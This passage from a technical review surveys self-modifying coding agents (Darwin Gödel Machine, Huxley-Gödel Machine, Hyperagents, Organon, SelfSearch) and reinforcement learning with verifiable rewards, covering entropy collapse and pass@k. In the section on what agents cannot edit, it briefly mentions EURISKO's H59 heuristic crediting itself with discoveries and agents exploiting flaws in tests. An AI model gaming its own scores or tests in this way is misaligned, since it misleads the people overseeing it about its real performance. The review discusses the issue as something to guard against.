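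3. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more.

The rule for choosing parents gives each agent the weight

w = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

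| Share of tasks solved | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working children | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Weight | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.045 |

An agent that solves half the tasks starts out about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth. Once it has ten working children, it is slightly less likely to be chosen than a childless agent that solves a fifth. An agent's chance falls to zero only if it solves every task. The rule reduces a parent's weight according to how many children it has, regardless of how well they perform.

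Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two benchmarks for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. SWE-bench consists of problems reported in real Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the initial agent. The strongest agents attempted up to 200 tasks there, and one run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. Some drop is normal, because the highest score on 50 tasks is usually due partly to luck.

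The initial agent could only view or overwrite whole files. Its descendants could view selected lines and replace short passages, and some made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best.

These changes helped much more with some language models than with others. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, against 19.0 percent for the initial agent. The best Polyglot agent had evolved using o3-mini to solve the benchmark tasks, and with either Claude model instead, it beat the initial agent by little more than one percentage point. Part of the gain on Polyglot may therefore have come from working around weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

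### What the archive contributes

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system. The scores are percentages of tasks solved on the subsets used in the search.

| Version | Which agent it edits next | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Weighted choice from the archive | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always the best | Highest scorer so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Fixed improver | Choice from the archive, but the initial agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
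| No archive | Latest version that can still edit code | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without an archive, the system gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. This version always builds on its latest working agent, even if that agent scores worse than the one before, so one bad edit harms every later agent. Only about 26 of its 80 new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 41 in the full system. The result shows that the system does worse when it can't return to a better version. Keeping a single copy of the best agent might have avoided much of the loss in performance. The result doesn't show that hill climbing gets stuck, because hill climbing wouldn't accept a lower-scoring agent.

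The version that always edits the best agent, as SICA does, is a fairer test of hill climbing. It achieved about two thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. The remaining third is evidence that branching from weaker agents helps, but it doesn't prove that the greedy search had reached a local optimum, because the search may just have needed more attempts. One could test this by generating many more edits from its final agent and an equal number from lower-scoring ones.

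Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The reduced versions scored at least eight points lower, a larger gap than the usual difference between full runs. Each SWE-bench ablation appears to have been run only once. Greedy search may also vary more from run to run, because one lucky score can determine what it builds on for a long time.

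The ancestry of the winning SWE-bench agent gives more direct evidence. At iterations 4 and 56, a new agent in this line scored lower than its parent, yet its descendants beat every earlier agent. A strict hill climber would have rejected both agents. Some of the apparent loss may be noise, since the score of an agent that solves 40 percent of tasks on average has a standard error of about six percentage points on a 60-task test. An archive is useful in either case, because it keeps agents that scored badly by chance as well as weaker agents that lead to better ones.

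The run with the fixed improver had the full archive, but the initial agent made every edit. Progress was good at first, then tapered off. The full system did better with the same rule for choosing parents, which suggests that later agents had become better at editing, not just at the test.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to choose high-scoring agents as parents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) measured how well such scores predict metaproductivity, the quality of an agent's descendants. After each search ended, they compared each agent's own score with the highest score among its descendants.

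On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between an agent's score and its best descendant's score was 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Giving more weight to agents with more tests lowered the Darwin Gödel Machine's correlation to 0.29. On Polyglot, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.38. Even a correlation of 0.44 means that an agent's score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because noise in either score lowers the measured one. Agents with more children also have more chances to produce a high scorer, whatever their own quality.

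Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Their estimate pools the test results of the whole clade:

estimate = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade).

Suppose two agents have two children each.

| | Own tests solved | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 19 of 40, or 0.475 |
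| Agent B | 9 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 24 of 40, or 0.600 |

Although A has the better score, B has the better clade. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to edit by *Thompson sampling*. It draws a random number for each agent from a beta distribution and edits the agent with the highest draw. The beta distribution describes how uncertain a success rate is after a given number of trials. Its parameters here are τ(1 + successes) and τ(1 + failures), where τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. Because τ starts at 1 and grows, the system explores early and concentrates on the strongest clades later. In the example, it would choose A over B about 13 percent of the time at the start, but only about once in 4,000 when a tenth of the budget is left.

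A new agent has no descendants, so its clade estimate is its own score. The method can't predict when a low-scoring new agent will have high-scoring children. It first has to pick that agent by chance, and the children's results then raise the estimate for the parent and all its ancestors.

The system also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one. Each test is a single task, and promising agents get more of them. The system adds an agent when the number of agents is no greater than the number of tests so far raised to the power 0.6. After 800 tests it has about 55 agents with an average of 15 tests each, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine runs 60 tests on every agent that passes the first ten.

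On SWE-bench, the clade estimate correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 when agents with more tests had more weight, and at 0.51 when all agents had equal weight. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant to avoid predicting a result from itself. The estimate still uses results from the agent's other descendants, which don't exist when the agent is new, so it is better at recognising a family that is already productive than at predicting which new agent will start one.

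They then gave each method 800 tests, starting from the same agent.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot | CPU-hours on SWE-bench | CPU-hours on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | did not finish | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine did best on both benchmarks, but on SWE-bench it led the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks out of 60. SICA's run on that benchmark broke down after 360 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's time savings are larger, though some come from keeping all processors busy rather than from choosing better parents. The correlations and final scores both support judging agents by their clades, but the evidence for a higher final score is still limited.

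A longer run with 8,000 tests raised the agent's score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the improved agent scored 40.1 percent, against 34.8 percent for its initial version, so most of the improvement carried over to new tasks. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved one fewer of these 207 tasks than the improved agent when using the same language model.

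### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about an ideal form of their method. Suppose an oracle could report, for any agent, how good the best agent in its clade is likely to be by the end of the search. A system with this oracle could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- only the quality of the final agent counts;
- tests are repeatable, so earlier events don't affect their results;
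- finding proofs uses none of the budget;
- each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

The proof also limits the machine to choosing between its current version and that version's newest child. The oracle gives the expected final result of each choice, so picking the one with the higher expected result is optimal. The system would therefore accept the planning step from the earlier example, despite its lower score.

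This is a good argument for judging an agent by its descendants, but it doesn't show that the Huxley-Gödel Machine is close to optimal. The real system has no oracle. It averages the results of existing descendants, while the theorem uses the expected best result among future ones. If one child solves 9 of 10 tasks and four others solve 2 of 10 each, the children's pooled rate is only 0.34. Giving the successful child more tests reduces the problem. If it solved 81 of 90, the pooled rate would rise to about 0.68. The theorem also assumes that proofs use no resources, which removes the main practical obstacle to building a Gödel machine.

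### Making the improver editable

The link between solving tasks and self-improvement is weaker outside programming. An agent that learns to write better poems doesn't become better at editing its code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also point out that the Darwin Gödel Machine never changes how it proposes improvements, a step that people designed specifically for coding. Their system puts the part that solves tasks and the part that edits agents into one program, and lets the agent rewrite both.

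They tested it on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and on writing reward functions, which are scoring rules for training a simulated robot. They ran each method five times, with 100 iterations per run. The table gives median scores on unseen tasks, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.71 (0.59–0.75) | 0.37 (0.36–0.44) |
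| Fixed improver | 0 (0–0.13) | 0.21 (0.18–0.35) |
| No archive | 0 (0–0.56) | 0.12 (0–0.35) |

The full system clearly did better, but the initial agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Guessing whether a paper was accepted should be right about half the time. Until an edit fixes the format, every change scores the same, so the agent starts on a plateau rather than at a local optimum. An agent that failed the first few tests in either field also skipped the full set of tests in both, which made the plateau wider. The comparison is therefore better evidence that an archive helps a search cross a plateau than that it helps one escape a local optimum. As in the earlier experiment, the version without an archive always replaced itself with its newest child.

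Zhang and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant under the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five pairs of runs, this test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, so the reported values below 0.05 presumably come from a one-sided test. In that case, the full system must have done better in all five pairs.

The robot task also contained a local optimum. The agents had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Standing tall is a reasonable solution, but jumping is better. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task often got only as far as standing, whereas the new system's agents nearly always found jumping. The two systems' overall scores did not differ significantly.

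In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured metaproductivity more directly by moving agents from these runs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The agents scored zero at first. They then made new task-solving agents for 50 iterations while their editing part stayed fixed, and the best of these reached a median of 0.63. With the initial agent's editing part, the same process gave a score of zero. Moving only the editing part gave 0.62, so nearly all the benefit came from better editing. Among other things, the moved agents had learned to record which earlier changes had worked.

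These agents scored zero but had great potential, the kind of mismatch Wang and colleagues describe. But their advantage may be mainly speed. When the whole system could keep changing for 200 iterations, it reached 0.64 starting from the transferred agents and 0.61 starting from the initial one, a difference that was not significant. On Polyglot, the version with an editable improver did no better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which already worked well there.

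### Changing the search during a run

In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that revises its search while it works on a single problem. It writes programs to solve the problem, examines the record of its attempts, and can change how it selects parents, proposes candidates, stores results or divides work among helpers. It keeps its population and history after such a change, and can undo the change if it doesn't help.

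One of the problems was the 26-circle packing on which EvoDiverse reached 2.546. Organon's best result had stayed at 2.6287 for 17 attempts. The agent discovered that the results of some of its programs depended on how long they ran, so running the same code again didn't reproduce the best packing. New candidates therefore started from packings worse than the recorded best. The agent began storing the circles' coordinates, and the total rose to 2.6353. Ahmed and colleagues call the stall a plateau, though it was caused by what the search passed on to new candidates, and the criterion could still distinguish good packings from bad ones.

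Other runs had different problems. In a task about sorting stacks of boxes, large redesigns had succeeded only when they started from short programs, but the search kept only the highest scorers, which were long. The agent changed the rule to preserve the best short program. On a graphics-processor task, the problem was measurement noise, which more variety among candidates would not have reduced. Measured speeds varied randomly by about 5 percent, which made candidates hard to rank, so the agent averaged repeated measurements. Its best speedup then rose from 3.29x to 5.93x.

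A change to the search can also make it worse. In one run, a new survival rule was reversed, so it kept the five weakest candidates. The agent noticed the error and restored a discarded candidate from the record. The eventual winner descended from that candidate.

How much the revisions helped overall is less clear. On 14 of 21 tasks, at least 70 percent of the improvement came after the agent's first revision, but most of it would probably have come then anyway, because the median run made that revision after only four of at most 100 attempts. Among four search methods using the same language model, Organon did best on all ten programming-contest problems, though two of the others found slightly better circle packings. Ahmed and colleagues leave isolating the effect of each revision to future experiments.

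### Searching without a score

If benchmark scores predict the performance of an agent's descendants so poorly, a search might do without them. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) tested this idea. The agent gets an editable copy of its own code and detailed records of the previous round of self-modification, including failed actions and the changes made. It decides what to improve, edits the copy and checks that it works. The new version then performs the next round. The search never uses a benchmark task or rejects a version for a low score.

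Two lines of agents ran side by side for ten generations and could read each other's latest records. One line had instructions to look for missing abilities, and the other to get better at changing its approach when something failed. Yang and colleagues then tested the last agent of each line on three benchmarks, using two families of language models. Of the 12 results, ten were better than the initial agent's, one was the same and one was worse. The largest gain was from 43.8 to 55.1 percent, on a test of work in a computer terminal.

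They also compared the method with two searches that used scores on ten development tasks. One always revised its latest version, and the other chose parents from an archive. The figures for SelfSearch are averages of its two final agents, and the tests exclude the development tasks.

| Search | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 | SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 | Multilingual, GPT-5.6 | Multilingual, DeepSeek-V4 |
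|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 76.4% | 81.8% | 53.3% | 68.3% |
| Latest version, with scores | 77.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Archive, with scores | 76.4% | 86.4% | 56.7% | 70.0% |
| SelfSearch | 76.8% | 87.3% | 59.2% | 70.0% |

SelfSearch did about as well as the other searches and cost less. It cost $6.52 with the GPT models, compared with $7.53 and $12.35 for the others, and $4.03 with the DeepSeek models, compared with $7.90 and $8.59. But the other searches had little reliable information to use, because a ten-task score has a standard error of about 13 points for an agent that solves 80 percent of tasks on average. The result shows that a very noisy score may not be worth its cost, but it is much weaker evidence about searches that use hundreds of tests.

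SelfSearch always continues from its latest version, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did without an archive, but SelfSearch improved while that system barely improved. SelfSearch used much newer language models, made ten successive changes instead of up to 80, and checked its edits as it went. A model that usually makes sensible changes can improve for a while even if nothing filters out the bad ones. Yang and colleagues' ablations on 120 SWE-bench tasks suggest that the records and the evolving editor both help, but with DeepSeek, removing either lowered the score by only 2.9 points, or about three tasks.

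A search that doesn't score its candidates can't get stuck at a local optimum of a score, but it can still run short of useful changes. In the GPT run, the early changes gave the agent better ways to edit and view files and to recover from failures. In the last three generations, every change listed for either line concerned tools for reading the agent's own records. Those tools make the next round of self-modification easier, but may do little for other programming work. The agent also can't tell when it has become worse. One DeepSeek agent got worse on the multilingual benchmark, and only the evaluation after the search revealed it.

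The experiment therefore shows that a search can make early progress without a score. Ten generations are too few to tell whether it can keep improving or whether errors eventually build up.

### What the agents cannot change

All these systems modify themselves, but each leaves important parts of the search out of the agent's reach.

| System | What the agent can edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
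| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, instructions and working routine | Model weights, tests, archive, choice of parents and the step that proposes improvements |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its own code | Model weights, tests and the rules for choosing which agent to edit or test |
| Hyperagents | How it solves tasks and how it edits agents | Model weights, tasks, evaluation and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |
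| Organon | Nearly all of its search, including memory and choice of parents | Model weights, official evaluator and number of attempts |
| SelfSearch | All the code in its repository | Model weights, the loop that runs the model and its tools, and the budget |

These limits guard against cheats like EURISKO's H59, a heuristic that recorded itself as a source of other heuristics' discoveries. An agent that can't edit its official score can't raise it by rewriting the record, although it may still exploit flaws in the tests. But the same limits prevent the agent from fixing a stall caused by a part it can't edit. If the rule for choosing parents keeps favouring an unproductive line of agents, a Darwin Gödel Machine agent can improve its editing tools but can't redirect the search.

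In each of these systems the language model's weights stay the same, so every gain has to come from using an existing model better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training script and update the model as well. They didn't try this because of the computing power it would need and the complexity it would add.

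## Language models trained on their own outputs

Developers can change a language model's weights by training it on its own answers, instead of editing the program around it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts such methods by the source of the learning signal: the model's own answers, its own judgement of them, or experience from outside. A common method for mathematics and programming is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model writes the answers and a separate program checks them.

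1. The model writes several answers to each question. It builds each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing every token at random from a probability distribution.
2. The checker gives an answer 1 point if it matches the known solution or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.
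4. The adjusted model writes the answers for the next round.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a common formula for how strongly training reinforces or discourages each answer. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the average score for that question, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the scores don't differ, so there is nothing to learn from, and Cui and colleagues drop the question from that round. The model is therefore on a plateau for any question it always fails, though it has no room to improve on questions it always solves.

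### Answers that never come up

Suppose the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a question correctly on each try. The chance that a batch of 64 tries contains the right answer is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or about 0.6 percent. If the question comes up ten times during training, the chance is still about 6 percent, and it would take about 6,900 tries to reach a 50 percent chance. An answer with a 10 percent chance per try appears in 99.9 percent of batches. Training therefore mostly reinforces answers the model already gives fairly often.

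*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model normally gives every possible answer a probability above zero. But many right answers are so unlikely that no realistic number of samples would include them. The evolutionary search on the Jump function had the same problem.

An answer can still become more likely without appearing in a batch, because all answers depend on the same weights. Suppose the right answer needs two unusual steps, each with a 1 percent chance, for a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. If training on easier questions raises the chance of the first step to 50 percent, the full answer has a chance of 1 in 200, and a batch of 64 contains it 27 percent of the time. Researchers disagree about how often training on easier questions helps with harder ones in this way in practice.

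### Why the answers become more alike

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the tokens and p is the probability of each. With natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, the entropy is 0.17. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages this figure over all the tokens in a model's answers to get an overall measure of exploration.

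Entropy usually falls during training, and a fall to a very low level is called an *entropy collapse*. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which time it had stopped exploring. If every token were a choice between two options, the less likely option's probability would have fallen from about 4.6 to 1.3 percent.

A model can lose a right answer even though the checker rewards it in full. Suppose it answers a question in three ways: a common method that works, a rare method that also works, and a wrong one. Cui and colleagues show that under the basic training rule, the *logit* of an answer, the number from which the model computes its probability, changes by

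Δz = η · p · A,

where η is the learning rate, p is the answer's present probability and A is its advantage. Both right answers have the same advantage, but the common one has a larger p and so gets a bigger push. The table follows this rule in very small steps and leaves out sampling noise.

| | Start | | | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common method, right | 40.0% | 79.8% | 93.2% | 97.7% |
| Rare method, right | 4.0% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
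| Wrong method | 56.0% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| Accuracy | 44% | 83% | 95% | 99% |

Accuracy more than doubles, while the rare method loses almost three quarters of its share. About 93 percent of batches of 64 would contain it at the start, but only about half would at the end. This matters if only the rare method can solve a harder question. The natural policy gradient, another rule that Cui and colleagues analyse, would avoid this loss. It changes the logit in proportion to A alone, so the two right methods would keep their ratio of ten to one, and the rare one would grow to about 9 percent.

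Cui and colleagues show that entropy falls when likely answers have high advantages and rises when rare answers do. In their measurements, likely answers kept doing better on average, so entropy kept falling. The effect was larger on easy questions.

### The price of each point

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, for 2,400 steps each. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90 percent, so the last two thirds of the training achieved very little. Performance R followed entropy closely along the curve

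R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a is 20 and b is 60, for instance, R is about 36 percent at an entropy of 0.2 and 39 percent at 0.05. It can't exceed 40 percent, because entropy can't go below zero. After fitting the curve to the first 36 steps of training for one family of models, Cui and colleagues predicted the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

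A close fit doesn't prove that low entropy stops the progress. A model that has learned the right answers has good reason to be confident, so entropy and the number of errors would fall together even if low entropy weren't the cause. Cui and colleagues don't claim that the curve is universal, and they note that researchers using other models or data have seen different patterns.

A better test is to keep entropy up and see whether performance improves. Cui and colleagues did this by restricting the updates that reduce entropy most. The *Recipe* documentation for verl, the training software they used, reports average gains of 2.0 percent over the standard method for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4 percent for one with 32 billion. The larger model gained about 15 percent on each of two sets of questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, but each set has only 30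 questions, so these figures are less certain than the averages. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues, however, that the method estimates inaccurately how much each update changes entropy and restricts tokens useful for exploration.

Training settings also affect entropy. Most systems limit how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, a token at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, while one at 90 percent can rise almost to 100 percent. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* finds that adjusting these limits can prevent entropy from collapsing. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists these limits as one of three influences on entropy, along with the variety of the training data and the use of answers from earlier versions of the model.

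*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that a looser upper limit prevents collapse, but performance still stalls later. It also warns that when entropy is too high, noise obscures the learning signal.

Entropy per token can also be a misleading measure of variety. Wu and colleagues had models answer each question 32 times and measured how much the final answers varied. In ProRL, a model trained for an unusually long time, entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Its wording became less predictable while its answers became more alike. Accuracy rose from 54.5 to 65.4 percent, so some of this narrowing was useful.

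### One attempt or 256

*Pass@k* is the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Researchers usually draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that k answers drawn from the n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

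where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, pass@5 is about 78 percent.

Training can increase the number of questions a model answers correctly in one attempt while reducing the number it answers correctly at least once in many attempts. Suppose the untrained model has a 10 percent chance of answering each of ten questions correctly on any attempt, while the trained model has a 90 percent chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three.

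| Attempts per question | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 63% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The next table gives results for one 7-billion-parameter model on 821 mathematics problems it had not trained on.

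| Training steps | 0 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in one attempt | 10.2% | 25.1% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Solved in 256 attempts | 69.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only three on new problems, and the share of new problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by more than four points. Moderate training did much less harm. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, the trained models solved between 67.0 and 69.7 percent of problems within 256 attempts, and three of the six slightly beat the base model.

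Comparing individual questions gives a similar result. On one AIME set, the base model solved 23 of the 30 questions in up to 1,024 attempts, and a trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. On a sample of programming problems, a trained model failed four that its base model had solved and solved one that its base model had not.

A model given many attempts can also get a question right by guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given question about 64 percent of the time. A base model's answers are more varied than a trained model's, so it is more likely to get a question right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On AIME, they found valid reasoning from the base model on five of the six questions they could judge, and from the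 trained model on four of six. These samples are small, but the programming results support the finding, because it is hard to pass a full set of software tests by luck.

To test whether low entropy explained the loss, Yue and colleagues made the trained model's token choices more random until its entropy matched the base model's. With many attempts per problem, the trained model then solved slightly more problems than before but still fewer than the base model, so low entropy was only part of the cause. This makes sense if training has changed which answers the model produces. In the example of the two working methods, extra randomness would bring back some wrong answers along with the rare right ones.

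The trained model is clearly better for someone who needs a single answer. But performance over many attempts matters more for continued self-improvement, because the next round of training can reinforce only answers that the current model produces.

### Counting gains and losses

Wu and colleagues gave trained and untrained models between 256 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test, and compared which questions each model solved at least once. The results for ProRL's second version are below.

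| | ProRL solved it | ProRL did not |
|---|---|---|
| Base model solved it | 2,388 | 175 |
| Base model did not | 48 | 793 |

After training, the model solved 48 questions it had missed before and missed 175 it had solved before. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight comparisons of this kind. A model with a very small chance of solving a question may solve it in one set of attempts and miss it in another, but this should produce gains about as often as losses. The imbalance is too large for chance to explain in five of the eight comparisons. Chance could easily explain it in the other three, which had 16 gains against 23 losses, 83 against 104, and 3 against 4.

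Much of the effect of training was to make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL solved 96 percent of problems in one attempt, compared with 12 percent for the base model, but both solved 100 percent when given 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28 percent in one attempt and the base model 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30 percent and the base model 40 percent.

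Wu and colleagues tested another model on a set of olympiad problems over 300 steps of training, and it failed on more previously solved problems as training went on. By step 30, it could solve 13 problems that it couldn't solve before training, but could no longer solve 22 that it had solved before. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. The share it could solve in 256 attempts fell from 88.0 percent before training to 79.7 percent at step 300.

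These counts are based only on whether the final answer is correct, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. With 8,192 attempts, even random guessing would almost certainly hit the right answer to any AIME question. The base model's lead on AIME, 93.3 to 83.3 percent, is therefore weak evidence that it can solve more problems by reasoning. The programming and puzzle results are harder to explain by guessing.

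Training on outside material can increase the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues trained one model on the same data by reinforcement and by imitation of written solutions. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the base model solved 63.2 percent when allowed 256 attempts at each question. Reinforcement lowered this to 55.2 percent and imitation raised it to 66.9 percent, although reinforcement did better when only one attempt was allowed. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The small model could therefore learn solutions that its own samples didn't provide.

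### Evidence of new solutions

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, reach a different conclusion. They report that prolonged training can uncover strategies "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling". Their method has several features meant to keep the model exploring:

- separate upper and lower limits on how much an update can change a probability;
- concentration on questions that produce both right and wrong answers;
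- a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model;
- regular replacement of that reference copy, so that the model can move further over time.

Wu and colleagues' data support part of the claim. The base model failed every attempt at the 48 gained questions, and on three kinds of puzzle, ProRL's first version kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Of the 48 questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the suggestion that further training adds most in areas where the base model was trained less.

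A model's failure to find an answer in a limited number of attempts doesn't show that the answer is "inaccessible" to it. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700 at the 95 percent confidence level. Training may have made an extremely rare answer common rather than created it. This hardly matters for a practical search, since an answer that nobody could have found in a reasonable time is effectively new.

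The two papers share four authors and are compatible, because *ProRL* concerns whether training can reach new solutions, while Wu and colleagues count how many it gains and loses. It is unclear which of ProRL's features helped. Wu and colleagues compare complete training recipes and say that isolating the effect of each feature would take further experiments. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the original model, without ProRL's other features, the trained model did much worse at 128 attempts. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

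The dispute continued in 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, whose full title adds "Beyond the Base Model". A curriculum is a planned order of training tasks, usually from easier to harder, and the example of the two unusual steps shows how one could help a model reach a very rare answer. For the methods that Yue and Wu tested, the evidence suggests that training mostly makes a model reliable at what it could already do, but it doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Cui and colleagues attribute the ceiling they observed to the loss of entropy, not to reinforcement learning itself. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the much larger models that leading companies train.

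### When the model marks its own work

An outside checker limits training to questions with answers it can verify. Without one, a model can score its own answers, for example by treating its most common answer to each question as correct. Suppose that on some questions, the model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time and a single wrong answer 40 percent of the time. On the others, it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, one wrong answer 50 percent, and various other wrong answers 20 percent. Training then pushes the most common answer towards 100 percent on every question, including those where it is wrong.

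| | 60 of the first kind, 40 of the second | 40 of the first kind, 60 of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 48% | 42% |
| Accuracy after | 60% | 40% |
| Solved in 64 attempts, before | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Solved in 64 attempts, after | 60% | 40% |

In the first case, accuracy rises to 60 percent and stops there, while in the second it declines. The model's own score, which measures agreement with its most common answer, rises to 100 percent in both cases, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

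The model's incorrect scoring of its own answers causes the damage here, since an outside checker would have rewarded the right answer to every question. The loss of variety then makes the damage hard to undo, because if developers add a checker only at the end, the model's samples no longer include right answers to the second kind of question for it to reward.

Early progress is therefore poor evidence that a model can judge its own work. *No Free Lunch* (2025), a paper on training with a model's internal feedback, notes that when rewards come from a reliable checker, performance rises as entropy falls. Training that only made a model more confident might bring some of the same gains at first, as in the table's first column. Wu and colleagues also cite work by Shao and others in which models improved even with noisy or spurious rewards.

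A model's confidence can also become less reliable during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* found that the more a model's entropy had collapsed, the less its confidence matched its accuracy. That study used outside checks, but the finding suggests that when a model uses its confidence to choose its training examples, each round could make the next round's choices worse.

In EURISKO, Lenat had to catch errors of this kind himself. A language model's developers can catch them with a small set of questions with known answers that are never used for training. If accuracy on those questions falls while the model's scores for its own outputs rise, its self-assessment is wrong. Developers can also keep an archive of earlier copies of the model and sample from it, because an older copy may still correctly answer questions that the current one gets wrong.

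## Search with a criterion that moves

Questions with known answers can show that a model misjudges itself, but any fixed set of questions eventually becomes too easy to separate good systems from better ones. Suppose a search tests each agent on its own random draw of 50 tasks, and two agents both score near 90 percent. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 · 0.9 · 0.1/50), or 6 points, so the scores must differ by about 12 points to be two standard errors apart, but an agent at 90 percent can gain at most 10.

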